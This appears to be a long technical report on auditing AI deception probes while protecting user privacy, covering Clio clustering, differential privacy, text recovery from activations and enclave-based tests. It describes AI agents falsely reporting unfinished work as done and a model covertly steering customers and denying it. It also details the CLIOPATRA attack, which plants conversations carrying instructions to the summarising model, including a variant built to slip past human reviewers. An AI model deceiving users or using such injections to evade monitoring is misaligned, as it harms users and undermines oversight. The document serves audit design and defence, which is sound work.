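The Oxford figures leave out a facet that Anthropic withdrew because it suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic says it released most of the clusters that described misuse of Claude and held back only those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a brief reason for each omission.

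The Stanford team's paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes the removals differently. It says Anthropic removed conversations that did not comply with its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. Someone who read only this paper could conclude that the data contained no misuse, but Anthropic says most of the misuse was still there.

Small removals could matter more in an audit of flagged conversations. If a developer withheld 4.28% of the 10,899 flagged conversations, auditors would miss about 466, which is more than half the number in which the model really deceived someone (900).

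The Stanford researchers received 891 clusters across 17 facets, each with its size, a description, and a breakdown by every other facet. They could see, for example, that about 24% of conversations about legal and financial matters were high-stakes. An auditor could use the same kind of breakdown to compare flag rates between topics or between model versions.

However, the partnerships began in February, and Anthropic didn't publish the first results until August. Its own researchers refine their questions over weeks of repeated runs, but it decided that outsiders couldn't do the same because every new dataset would need another privacy review. An auditor who wanted to follow up on a puzzling cluster would have the same problem.

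### Whether a cluster can expose a user

Before the pilot's data came out, Anthropic wrote a threat model listing the harms and attackers it wanted to guard against, based partly on draft European guidelines on anonymisation. The listed harms are linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person or about a small group such as a local congregation, and exposing an organisation's private plans.

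The imagined attacker is a competent outsider who has all the published data, anything else a member of the public could find, and the most capable AI models. The attacker can succeed without singling out one person. Anthropic considers narrowing a cluster to twenty real people much worse if the cluster is about ending a relationship than if it is about swimming.

Anthropic gave this document and the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London and asked them to try to identify a user or otherwise cause one of the listed harms. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available, but did not succeed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated wording distinctive to that software. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since the link revealed nothing about any identifiable user, but it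 plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies.

The Imperial team worked from finished results. An attacker who can influence what goes into Clio may do better, as *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of the system. The researchers mixed 100 synthetic medical chats, which served as targets, with real WildChat conversations. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

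The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster. The planted conversations bring the cluster up to the minimum size even though it contains only one real user. They also contain instructions meant to make the summarising model mention the disease.

Against a version of Clio running on Qwen models, the attack extracted the correct disease in up to 65% of cases, with nearly 100% precision. Anthropic had not designed Clio's instructions for those models. With Claude models, the attack named a disease for 17% of the targets and was right every time. A language model that guessed from the known facts alone was right for 22% of all targets, but the attacker could not be sure that any particular guess was correct.

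These tests used only 1,000 WildChat conversations. With 100,000, the attack on the Claude version worked for just 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The data also always included the target's chat, whereas a study that samples traffic at random will usually miss any particular conversation.

The results for Clio's automated privacy check are more worrying because they don't depend on sample size. Annamalai and colleagues ran the check on 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none. More than half received the top score for privacy. In the pilot, Anthropic's staff also reviewed each description. The study includes a version of the attack disguised to get past human reviewers. This version made the descriptions much less likely to mention a target's age, gender or symptoms, but the researchers did not measure whether it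 would get past a person.

Anthropic considers an attack like this possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an outsider would have to plant conversations without knowing which dates the study would cover or what question the researchers would ask. Enough of those conversations would then have to survive random sampling, form a tight cluster, and pass automated and human review.

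Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may have both the inside knowledge and a motive. The protection then depends mainly on how hard it is to insert a very large number of conversations, perhaps millions. They cite Anthropic's reports on misuse as evidence that malicious actors operate at that scale. They also argue that a privacy audit should assume a stronger attacker than what seems most practical today.

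Anthropic's threat model covers an outsider who plants conversations and a malicious researcher who designs a study, but not someone who does both. An auditor could do both, since they would know the questions in advance and, if audits were regular, the dates too. A developer could reduce this risk by choosing an audit period that ended before the auditor submitted any questions. It could also adopt formal guarantees like those in URANIA, a related system that resisted the attack better.

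### Using the probe as a filter

An auditor interested in deception would learn little from a random sample. At the rate of deception assumed earlier, a sample of 250,000 conversations contains about 25 deceptive ones. Annamalai and colleagues used a minimum cluster size of 50, so all 25 together would be too few to form a cluster.

For questions about harm, Anthropic advises its research partners to add an option such as "nothing notable", or to cluster only conversations that a separate classifier has flagged. Clio already supports such a filter. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a small Claude model judge whether each conversation in a sample related to US politics, and clustered only those that did.

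A probe could do the same for deception. In the earlier example, Clio would start from the 10,899 flagged conversations, about 8% of which are deceptive. The auditor might then learn that half the flags came from fiction and role-play, and that several hundred came from agents that reported unfinished work as finished.

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio in a similar way to examine Anthropic's misuse classifiers. They asked a Claude model to rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The classifiers had wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics and requests for help with CVs, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. An auditor who found similar patterns in a deception probe's flags could tell the developer what to fix without seeing any conversations.

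The question used to group conversations determines whether the deceptive ones end up together. Suppose Clio grouped the 10,899 flagged conversations by topic into about 218 clusters, averaging 50 conversations each. If the 900 deceptive ones were spread evenly, each cluster would contain about four. The cluster descriptions would be about tax returns or travel plans and would probably not mention deception. To group the deceptive conversations together, the auditor would have to ask what the model did, for example whether its final message contradicted anything earlier in the conversation.

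Filtering also changes the privacy risk. A pool of 10,899 flagged conversations is close in size to the 10,000 conversations that Annamalai and colleagues used in another test, where the attack on the Claude version succeeded for 8% of targets. An attacker could write planted conversations that trigger the probe, and if the developer clustered every flagged conversation, random sampling would no longer remove most of the planted ones. But the probe would also have to flag the target's conversation, and it flags only about one conversation in 900.

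### Cases too rare to form a cluster

Even with the filter, Clio would drop the rarest kinds of deception. Suppose that in 40 of the 900 real cases the model steered customers towards one company's products and denied doing so. With a minimum of 50, Clio would drop this cluster. An auditor would want to know about it more than about hundreds of careless claims that work was finished, because it could be a sign that someone had tampered with the model.

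Clio might instead add the 40 conversations to another cluster. Anthropic says it merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities. The auditor might then read that users compared products and asked for recommendations. That summary would be true of the merged cluster but would omit the only part that mattered to the audit.

Clio also requires each cluster to include a minimum number of accounts, so if an agent lied 200 times to one user, Clio would still drop the cluster. Anthropic's plan to raise this minimum would protect users better but hide more of these cases.

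Readers can infer a rare case from simple counts, even when its category is suppressed. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Clio would suppress the remaining category for being too small, but anyone could work out that one user showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm in itself. From a similar count, an auditor could infer that one flagged conversation involved a hidden goal, but would have no way to learn what the model had said.

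Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic's safety staff therefore use a separate version. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that authorised staff can link this version's results to individual accounts, that it has no minimum cluster size, and that a few staff members can read the conversations behind a suspicious cluster.

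### Questions that presuppose a problem

The wording of a question can also produce false findings. If an auditor asked how the assistant had misled the user, Claude would give an answer for every conversation, including those in which the assistant had misled nobody. Anthropic warns its partners that Claude will find a fault, however small, if the question requires one, and that the resulting clusters will overstate how often things go wrong.

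Anthropic presents the separate classifier and the "nothing notable" option as alternatives. An auditor would need both with a probe like the one in the example. Without a way to answer "no", Claude would describe a deception in each of the 9,999 false alarms too.

The descriptions are also exaggerated. The original instructions told the model to slightly prefer clusters that clearly described harmful behaviour, which is useful for catching misuse. But according to Anthropic, a correct answer given without caveats can end up in a cluster about "overconfidence", and ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". A cluster titled "Assistant conceals errors from users" might consist mostly of conversations in which the model just didn't mention that it was unsure.

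Anthropic recommends using multiple-choice questions to measure how common a behaviour is, and open-ended clusters only to illustrate the categories. An auditor could have a judging model answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to whether the assistant made a claim that the rest of the conversation contradicts. The share of "yes" answers would estimate the probe's precision, but the judging model's mistakes would affect the estimate.

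If the auditor knows how often the judge is right, it can correct for these. When the judge is equally accurate on deceptive and honest conversations and always answers yes or no,

precision = (share of "yes" answers + accuracy − 1) / (2 × accuracy − 1)

The judge in the earlier illustration was right 77.5% of the time and confirmed 27% of the flags. The formula gives a precision of (0.27 + 0.775 − 1) / 0.55, or about 8%, which is the true figure. But the result depends heavily on the accuracy the auditor assumes. If the auditor believed the judge was right 80% of the time, it would calculate about 12%, and at 75% it would calculate 4%.

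Measuring the accuracy that well is difficult. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on questions about a conversation's topic, and a manual review found that only about 3% of conversations clearly didn't belong in their cluster. Anthropic points out that no one should cite these results as evidence that Clio can accurately answer questions about how the model behaved. Topics are much easier to judge than honesty.

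Shao and colleagues at Stanford did their own check. For each facet, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's, which were right 56% of the time. They then rewrote the instructions until Claude got all ten right. A perfect score on ten new conversations would only make it unlikely that the true accuracy was below about 74%. This score is weaker evidence than that, because the team had adjusted the instructions using the same ten conversations.

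METR found a better way to check Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI. It compared estimates of this kind with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers, and the two were correlated. An auditor could do something similar by having the AI developer run the auditor's questions on transcripts from experiments in which researchers already know whether the model lied.

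Those transcripts might still differ from ordinary traffic. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

### Checking a description against its source

Outside researchers can't investigate a surprising result after it is published. Shao and colleagues report that about half of the conversations contained some kind of friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, and that the model's hallucinations were the source in 8.3% of those. That is about 4% of all conversations, or roughly 10,000 in their sample. Outside researchers can't open any of these to check whether the model really invented something or Claude misclassified the exchange. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that grouping the data this way rules out studying individual conversations.

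Running the questions again wouldn't settle it, because Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. A cluster about false reports of finished work might shrink by a third between audits without any change in the model. About one in ten conversations on Claude.ai also covers several topics, but each conversation goes into only one cluster per open-ended question. A long session in which an agent did nine things honestly and lied about the tenth could easily end up in a cluster about one of the nine.

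The Oxford facet that Anthropic withdrew shows that serious mistakes happen, and that careful staff can sometimes spot them from the descriptions alone. Anthropic had little reason to prefer one result over another in that case. A developer under audit would have an interest in the outcome, and even in good faith it could find more fault with a question that made its model look deceptive than with one that made it look good.

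An auditor could guard against this by reading a small sample of the original conversations on the developer's premises. If cluster summaries misdescribed 10% of conversations, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of those conversations. Reading the sample would expose 30 users, compared with the 400 needed to estimate precision from transcripts alone.

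## Adding noise to flag counts and activation statistics

Anthropic's protection for cluster summaries depends largely on attacks being difficult, so an easier attack could undo it. As a stricter approach, the developer can release only statistics with random noise added, under a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from them about one person. The noise barely affects large numbers but can distort small ones, which include some of the most important numbers in an audit of deception.

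### What differential privacy guarantees

An exact count can expose someone even without names. A developer might tell an auditor that its probe flagged 41 users in March, then correct the figure to 40 after one of them deleted her account. Anyone who saw both figures and knew she had left could work out that the probe had flagged her.

Differential privacy prevents this by making every possible output almost as likely without her data as with it. In the standard definition, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use for chatbot conversations, D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and M is the randomised procedure that produces the output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

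Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon is the privacy budget. At an epsilon of 1, including one record can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely. Delta, often one in a million or less, allows for cases in which that limit fails.

The inequality also limits how much the published output can change a reader's beliefs. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the flagged set includes a particular conversation. If delta is zero, the output can raise that estimate to at most 23% when epsilon is 1 and at most 94% when epsilon is 5. A system can therefore satisfy the definition and still protect people poorly.

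This limit, which de-identified transcripts lack, holds even if the reader already knows every other conversation in the dataset, or anything else. Later computation on a differentially private result can't weaken the guarantee either, unless it uses the original data again.

The epsilons of separate releases add up, a rule called simple composition. If a developer publishes one statistic with an epsilon of 1 and another with an epsilon of 2, the two together have an epsilon of at most 3. Statistics about non-overlapping groups of records, such as flags from different countries, are an exception. Each record affects only one statistic, so each statistic can use the whole privacy budget.

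Differential privacy doesn't stop a reader from learning general facts. If the statistics show that a model often lies about finished work, a reader learns something about everyone who uses that model for work, including people whose data the developer left out. It also doesn't protect users from the developer, which still has the conversations.

NIST, the US standards agency, notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used differential privacy successfully, but that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. A vendor may claim, for example, that its software makes re-identification impossible. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's final guidance on judging such claims. Besides the developer's claims about deception, an auditor would have to judge its privacy claims, starting with the size of epsilon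 and what counts as a record.

### One conversation or one person

If each conversation is a record, the guarantee covers one conversation at a time. For a user with 40 flagged conversations, the limit on what the output reveals about all of them together is 40 times epsilon. Even an epsilon of 1 per conversation gives a total of 40, which is practically no limit.

URANIA protects conversations in this way, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users to future work. *CALLIOPE* (2026), which describes a newer system for summarising AI use, also defines its guarantee for a single document. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes a method that protects users. The method first combines everything a user contributed, then clips the result so that no user can affect the output by more than a fixed amount.

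A developer can limit each user's effect on a count by capping how many of that user's conversations it includes. With a cap of five, one person can change the total by up to five, so the developer has to add five times as much noise as with a cap of one. A low cap needs less noise but undercounts cases where the model misled the same user repeatedly. An agent that lied to one user in 200 conversations would add only five to the total. The auditor could also ask for the number of affected users, but this would use more of the privacy budget.

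### The noise on a count

The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number z drawn from a distribution with density

(ε / 2) × e^(−ε|z|)

The curve peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Adding or removing one conversation changes the count by one, which moves the curve sideways by one. This changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, the limit set by the definition.

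The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. With an epsilon of 1 and one conversation per user, that is about 1.4, and the published count is within three of the true count 95% of the time. An error that small makes no practical difference to the 10,899 flags in the earlier example.

The noise makes a large difference when the developer reports a small count, such as three flagged conversations that were severe, for instance because the model hid a dangerous mistake in medical advice. The published number then has an 11% chance of being below 1.5, closer to zero than to three. If there were no severe conversations, the published number has the same 11% chance of being above 1.5. The developer can't solve this by publishing the count repeatedly so that the auditor can average out the noise, because each repetition uses more of the privacy budget.

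Noise also has little effect on estimates of precision. The language-model judge described earlier would confirm about 2,940 of the 10,899 flags. The developer could publish the counts of confirmed and rejected flags with an epsilon of 1 for both, since no conversation is in both groups. The noise would change the reported precision by a few hundredths of a percentage point, far less than the judge's mistakes would.

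### Reporting every week

An auditor may want a running total every week rather than one figure a year. A conversation flagged in January then counts towards every later total. If the developer computes each total separately and divides an epsilon of 1 equally among the 52 reports, the noise in each has a standard deviation of about 74. If the 10,899 flags were spread evenly over a year, 74 would be less than 1% of the final total but about a third of the first week's 210 flags.

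Counting only each week's new flags works much better. If each user has only one conversation all year, that conversation affects only one weekly count, so every count can use the full epsilon and has noise of about 1.4. The auditor can add up the weekly counts to get a running total, which has noise of about 10 after 52 weeks because the errors partly cancel.

This error still grows with the square root of the number of reports, which becomes a problem when updates are frequent. The binary tree mechanism, which *Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams* (2025) describes, reduces the growth by storing noisy sums over periods of different lengths. For weekly reports, these would be single weeks and blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks. The 52-week total adds a 32-week block, a 16-week block and a 4-week block, so it includes only three pieces of noise. But each piece is larger, because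 a conversation can belong to up to six blocks and the developer must divide the budget among them.

The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in a running total at an epsilon of 1, with one conversation per user.

| Method | 52 weekly reports | 8,760 hourly reports |
|---|---|---|
| Compute each total afresh and divide the budget | 74 | about 12,400 |
| Add noise to each period's new flags, then sum them | 10 by the end | 132 by the end |
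| Binary tree | up to 19 | up to 71 |

For weekly reports, the basic tree is less accurate than adding up noisy weekly counts unless the series is long. Newer methods reduce the tree's error further. *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (2026) reports a 25-fold reduction from the original mechanism, compared with a little more than eightfold for earlier versions of the tree. These improvements don't change how fast the error grows as the reports continue. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2026) proves that no method's largest error over the series can grow more slowly than the tree's.

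Protecting users who are flagged repeatedly takes more noise. Someone with one flagged conversation a week could affect all 52 weekly counts in a year, and protecting that person would raise the noise on each count from 1.4 to 74. Counting at most three conversations per user per year would reduce it to about 4.

### Summaries written from noisy keywords

Counts don't tell an auditor what the flagged conversations were about. Liu and colleagues built URANIA at Google to produce descriptions like Clio's with a formal guarantee. It works as follows:

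1. URANIA summarises and embeds each conversation, much as Clio does.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the cluster centres. URANIA assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but doesn't release the assignments.
3. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops the cluster if the result is below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. URANIA counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the most frequent.
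5. A language model writes a title and description from those keywords alone.

The last step needs no privacy budget because the model never receives a conversation. A name in a summary from the first step could reach the final description only if it was on the keyword list. Unlike Clio's protection, the guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a language model following instructions to leave out personal details.

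Liu and colleagues compared URANIA with their own simplified version of Clio, because Clio's code is not public. They used a public dataset of about a million chatbot conversations and measured what share of the simplified Clio's topics URANIA's summaries also covered. Coverage was 72.3% with the least noise and 7.8% with the most, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even without noise, coverage was only 90.7%, so the keywords lose some information too.

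These results required a large privacy budget. The budgets for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list add up to 17 at the setting with the least noise and 5 at the one with the most. At an epsilon of 17, the guarantee would allow a reader to go from a 10% suspicion to near certainty. Cutting the clustering budget from 10 to 8 and the keyword budget from 5 to 4 reduced the number of summaries by 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically misses some types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which.

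In another test, a language model compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversations and preferred URANIA's in 62% to 70% of cases. This preference may reflect the judge's biases more than the quality of the summaries. When a language model scored the summaries separately on a scale of 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while URANIA put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", from which an auditor could learn almost nothing.

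To test privacy, Liu and colleagues put one sensitive conversation among 99 ordinary ones in half of 200 runs and tried to tell from the summaries which runs included it. The AUROC was 0.53 with URANIA at an epsilon of 21, close to guessing, and 0.58 with the simplified Clio. Because the attack was weak even against the simplified Clio, the test provides little evidence about how well either system protects privacy.

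Annamalai and colleagues tried a stronger one. They ran the attack with planted conversations, described earlier, against a version of URANIA that they had made deliberately vulnerable by using the list of possible diseases as its keywords. Against Clio, every disease the attack named in this test was correct. Against URANIA, the share that was correct depended on epsilon and on the models running the system:

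| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon 25 | 51% | 15% | 35% | 48% |
| Epsilon 50 | 100% | 71% | 58% | 65% |

The noise can make URANIA name a disease that nobody in the cluster mentioned, so the attacker can't trust what it reads. This helped even at an epsilon of 25, where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless. Annamalai and colleagues chose such high values so they could compare URANIA with Clio, and they warn that these values would probably be inadequate in practice.

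*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) already applies URANIA to real conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana to create or edit images. Common uses are much easier to find this way than rare deception. A pool of 10,899 flagged conversations is also far smaller than the dataset Liu and colleagues tested, and the noise doesn't shrink with the pool.

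An auditor could avoid the clustering by writing the keyword list, which might include "fiction", "unfinished work reported as done" and "promotes one company's products". Since the list doesn't depend on any user's data, it uses none of the privacy budget. If a language model gave each flagged conversation up to five of these labels, the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 7 at an epsilon of 1. A noisy count of about 40 would therefore reveal the group of steered conversations that Clio dropped for being too small in the earlier example. But the auditor would have to think of the label first, and would still depend on the language model to apply it correctly.

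### Recovering text from activations

Several kinds of attack can recover text from the activations that an auditor would need to check the probe's scores.

The first attacks targeted embeddings like the ones Clio uses for clustering. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reviews methods that train a separate model to turn an embedding back into text. One method, vec2text, guesses a text, compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding, and repeatedly corrects the guess. These methods usually recover something close to the original but sometimes make mistakes.

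A language model's activations, also called hidden states, can reveal more. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that the most common type of language model is almost certainly injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same hidden state at the last token. For any two different prompts, the weights that would make these states coincide form a set so small that randomly initialized weights have zero probability of being in it, and standard training doesn't move them into it.

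The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so Nikolaou and colleagues also checked whether different prompts ever produced the same final state in six models. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

Injectivity means that the hidden states determine the prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract it. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, to do this. The hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it, so SIPIT can recover a prompt one token at a time. It runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state, then moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, a small model from 2019, it exactly recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

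SIPIT also recovered every ten-token prompt in a test on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, taking about 550 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor. At that speed per token, a 1,000-token conversation would take about 15 hours. This is only a rough estimate, because frontier models are much larger and conversations can be much longer.

Słowikowski and Majewski used a slower method on GPT-2 and recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, depending on how widely they searched. The method recovered content words almost perfectly and made most of its mistakes on common function words. An attacker would therefore be more likely to recover a user's name or illness than a preposition. The attacker can also tell when a recovery has failed, because the recovered text does not reproduce the original activations.

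Even the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next tokens can expose the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the injectivity proof to these probabilities and notes that trained models can often recover the prompt from them.

The attacks require different kinds of access:

| What the attacker has | What else the attack needs | What it recovers |
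|---|---|---|
| One embedding per text | A model trained to reverse embeddings | Often a close approximation |
| Next-token probabilities | A model trained to reverse them | Often the input, without a guarantee |
| Hidden states at every position of one layer | The language model itself, to test candidate tokens | The exact text in every test by Nikolaou and colleagues |
| Only the last token's hidden state | No efficient exact method known to Nikolaou and colleagues | The exact text in principle |

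An auditor with full access to the model (AL3 in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues) could run SIPIT on any activations the developer handed over. An auditor who lacks the weights, and so can't run SIPIT, might still submit many test prompts, collect the activations, and use the pairs to train a model that reconstructs text from activations. Giving an auditor activations for every token is therefore little different from giving them the transcript.

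### Scores, histograms and averages

A single probe score reveals far less than raw activations, since nobody can reconstruct a conversation from it. But a score released with a user ID or an exact time shows that the model may have deceived a particular person. A very precise score can also help identify a conversation, because anyone with the model, the probe and a suspected transcript could score the transcript and check for a match. Rounding scores to two decimal places would make this matching much harder.

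A histogram reveals even less, because it gives only the number of conversations in each score range. Each conversation falls into one range, so the developer can add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to every bar at a total epsilon of 1. If the histogram has 100 equal ranges, the auditor can estimate the flag rate at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. For a threshold of 0.9, for example, the auditor would add up the top ten bars, and the noise in that sum would have a standard deviation of about 4.5.

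The average activation of a large group of conversations usually reveals less about any one of them than the average of a small group, because each contributes less to it. The average of a group of one is that conversation's activations. Exact averages over larger groups can also expose a single conversation. If a developer published the average for 1,000 conversations and then for 999 of them, anyone could multiply each average by its group size and subtract to get the missing conversation's activations.

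A language model's output can leak information from an exact average, even to someone who never sees the average. In *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied steering vectors, which developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They made each vector by averaging the difference in activations between good and bad answers across a set of examples. Then they inserted one of two invented facts into the examples and tried to identify it from the steered model's text.

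With exact averages on Llama 2 7B, the attack had a false positive rate of 4% and a false negative rate of 1.8% when detecting whether a fact was present. Noise raised these rates to 10% and 19%. In most tests, the noisy vectors steered the models about as well as the exact ones. Goel and colleagues had between 290 and 1,000 examples for each behaviour, and the smallest sets had the weakest privacy guarantees.

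### A noisy average

An auditor might use the average activation of flagged conversations to see whether they have drifted away from the examples on which the developer trained the probe. To protect this average, the developer can use the method of Goel and colleagues. It represents each conversation by one vector and shrinks any that is too long, so that all have a length of at most 1. Replacing one conversation with another can then move the average by no more than 2/n, where n is the number of conversations. The developer adds Gaussian noise to each number in the average, with standard deviation

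σ = 2 × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (n × ε)

The calculation here uses an epsilon of 0.5, a delta of one in a million, and vectors of 4,096 numbers, with one conversation per user. The group size must be public, because the formula protects the contents of the group but not its size. For 10,000 flagged conversations, σ is about 0.002. The total length of the noise is √4096, or 64, times that:

| Flagged conversations | Noise per number | Length of the noise |
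|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 14 |
| 1 | 21 | about 1,400 |

The true average can't be longer than 1. If its length were 0.5, the noisy average for 10,000 conversations would still point in almost the same direction. For 100 conversations, the noise would be 27 times as long as the true average. Adding this much noise to a single conversation's vector would make the vector useless.

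An auditor who only wants to know how strongly a group activates the probe on average could get a rough answer from 100 conversations. Noise in a vector of 4,096 numbers is spread over 4,096 directions, but the probe uses only the direction given by its weights. Along that direction, the noise for 100 conversations has a standard deviation of just 0.21. The auditor couldn't use this average to detect changes in other directions, including new kinds of deception that the probe misses.

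Publishing averages from several layers uses more of the privacy budget. For their larger datasets, Goel and colleagues used five layers with an epsilon of 0.4 each, which adds up to 2. A developer that wanted to publish averages for all 46 layers of the model in the earlier cost estimate would have to give each layer a much smaller share of the budget or accept a weaker guarantee.

### What the auditor can no longer check

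Differential privacy is designed to make single cases hard to detect. An auditor might want to know whether a model has ever deceived a user about a medical emergency. If they start out thinking that one case and no cases are equally likely, a statistic with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero can make them at most 73% sure that it happened. If they are instead comparing no cases with three, each involving a different user, the limit is 95%, and a typical result would leave them less sure than that. These limits follow from the definition of differential privacy, so a better algorithm can't raise them.

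Without transcripts, the auditor also can't tell whether any particular flag was right. Suppose two developers each report 10,899 flags, but one uses a probe that is right 8% of the time and the other uses a probe that flags conversations at random. The auditor would see the same number of flags from both, and the histograms of scores could look the same too. The developers could also report how many flags their own judging models confirmed, but the auditor couldn't check the judges' work on those conversations.

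Enclaves can let outsiders verify that the developer ran the agreed code and added the noise. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that combines enclaves with noise. But neither makes the labels correct. If a developer found three severe cases, it could ask the three users for permission to show the auditor their full conversations.

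## Running the auditor's tests inside a secure enclave

An auditor can write a test, have it run on the developer's data and get back only the result, instead of receiving transcripts, summaries or noisy statistics from the developer. If the test runs in a secure enclave, which is designed to keep out even the machine's operator, the auditor can also hide the test from the developer.

### Sending the test to the data

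OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has promoted this idea since 2023. Its *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* uses an AI product's user log as its example. The company could publish the log, but privacy usually rules that out. It could bring researchers on site, as the US government does at secure data centres where an employee reviews and runs each researcher's code. Or it could offer a fixed set of queries, which limits outsiders to the questions the company expected.

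OpenMined proposes that the company give the auditor a fake log with the same structure as the real one. The auditor writes code that works on the fake log and submits it to the company. If the company approves it, the company's server runs the code on the real log and sends back the answer.

Under this arrangement the developer still reads the test. In *Position*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that evaluators need privacy too. They call this a mutual privacy problem because each side needs information that the other has good reason to keep secret. A developer that sees an evaluator's questions may train on them, even by accident. If it knows how the evaluator scores the test, it can raise the score without improving the system. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and weakened the pollution controls the rest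 of the time.

If a developer knew that an auditor would measure only the precision of a deception probe, it could raise the probe's threshold before the audit so that the probe flagged only the clearest cases. Precision would go up, but the probe would miss more lies.

Keeping the auditor's tests secret also has drawbacks. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who realised after an outside audit that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known the methods. Bucknall and colleagues respond that deeper access would bring many of the same benefits, although evaluators might spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew. They also accept that the public has an interest in how evaluators work, and suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators who keep their tests private.

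### One audit, step by step

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how outsiders tested a Google model in an enclave. Adapted to the 10,899 flagged conversations in the earlier example, the procedure would go like this:

1. The developer gives the auditor invented transcripts and activations in the same format as the real ones. The auditor uses them to write the test, and the two sides agree on which numbers may leave the enclave. Either side can hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
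2. One side starts the enclave with the agreed software, which has no screen, keyboard or remote login. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes with a private key that the manufacturer has certified. This signed report is the remote attestation. Each side compares the hashes with the ones it expects, and supplies a fresh random number that the report must include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
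4. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The developer uses it to open an encrypted channel and sends in the flagged transcripts, the activations and the probe. The auditor sends in its grading instructions the same way. The enclave decrypts everything in memory that the chip keeps encrypted against the rest of the machine.
5. The enclave runs the probe again and compares the new scores with the developer's. A grading model reads each transcript and decides whether the assistant deceived the user.
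6. The enclave releases the agreed numbers, such as how many flags the grading model confirmed, and shuts down. The memory key disappears with it.

At two bytes per number, the activations from a 1,000-token conversation take up 376 megabytes, and those from the whole flagged set about 4 terabytes. The developer could load only the activations from the layers that the probe reads, or load the model and recompute the activations from the transcripts. Recomputing them would show that they belong to those transcripts. Otherwise the developer could supply numbers that produce whatever scores it liked. But a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The Google test used one, and Trask and colleagues plan to work on clusters next.

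*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes that the enclave run an open-source language model, which both sides could inspect in advance. An outside auditor could then repeat the check regularly. The two sides would still have to agree on what the model should look for and what happens when it is wrong.

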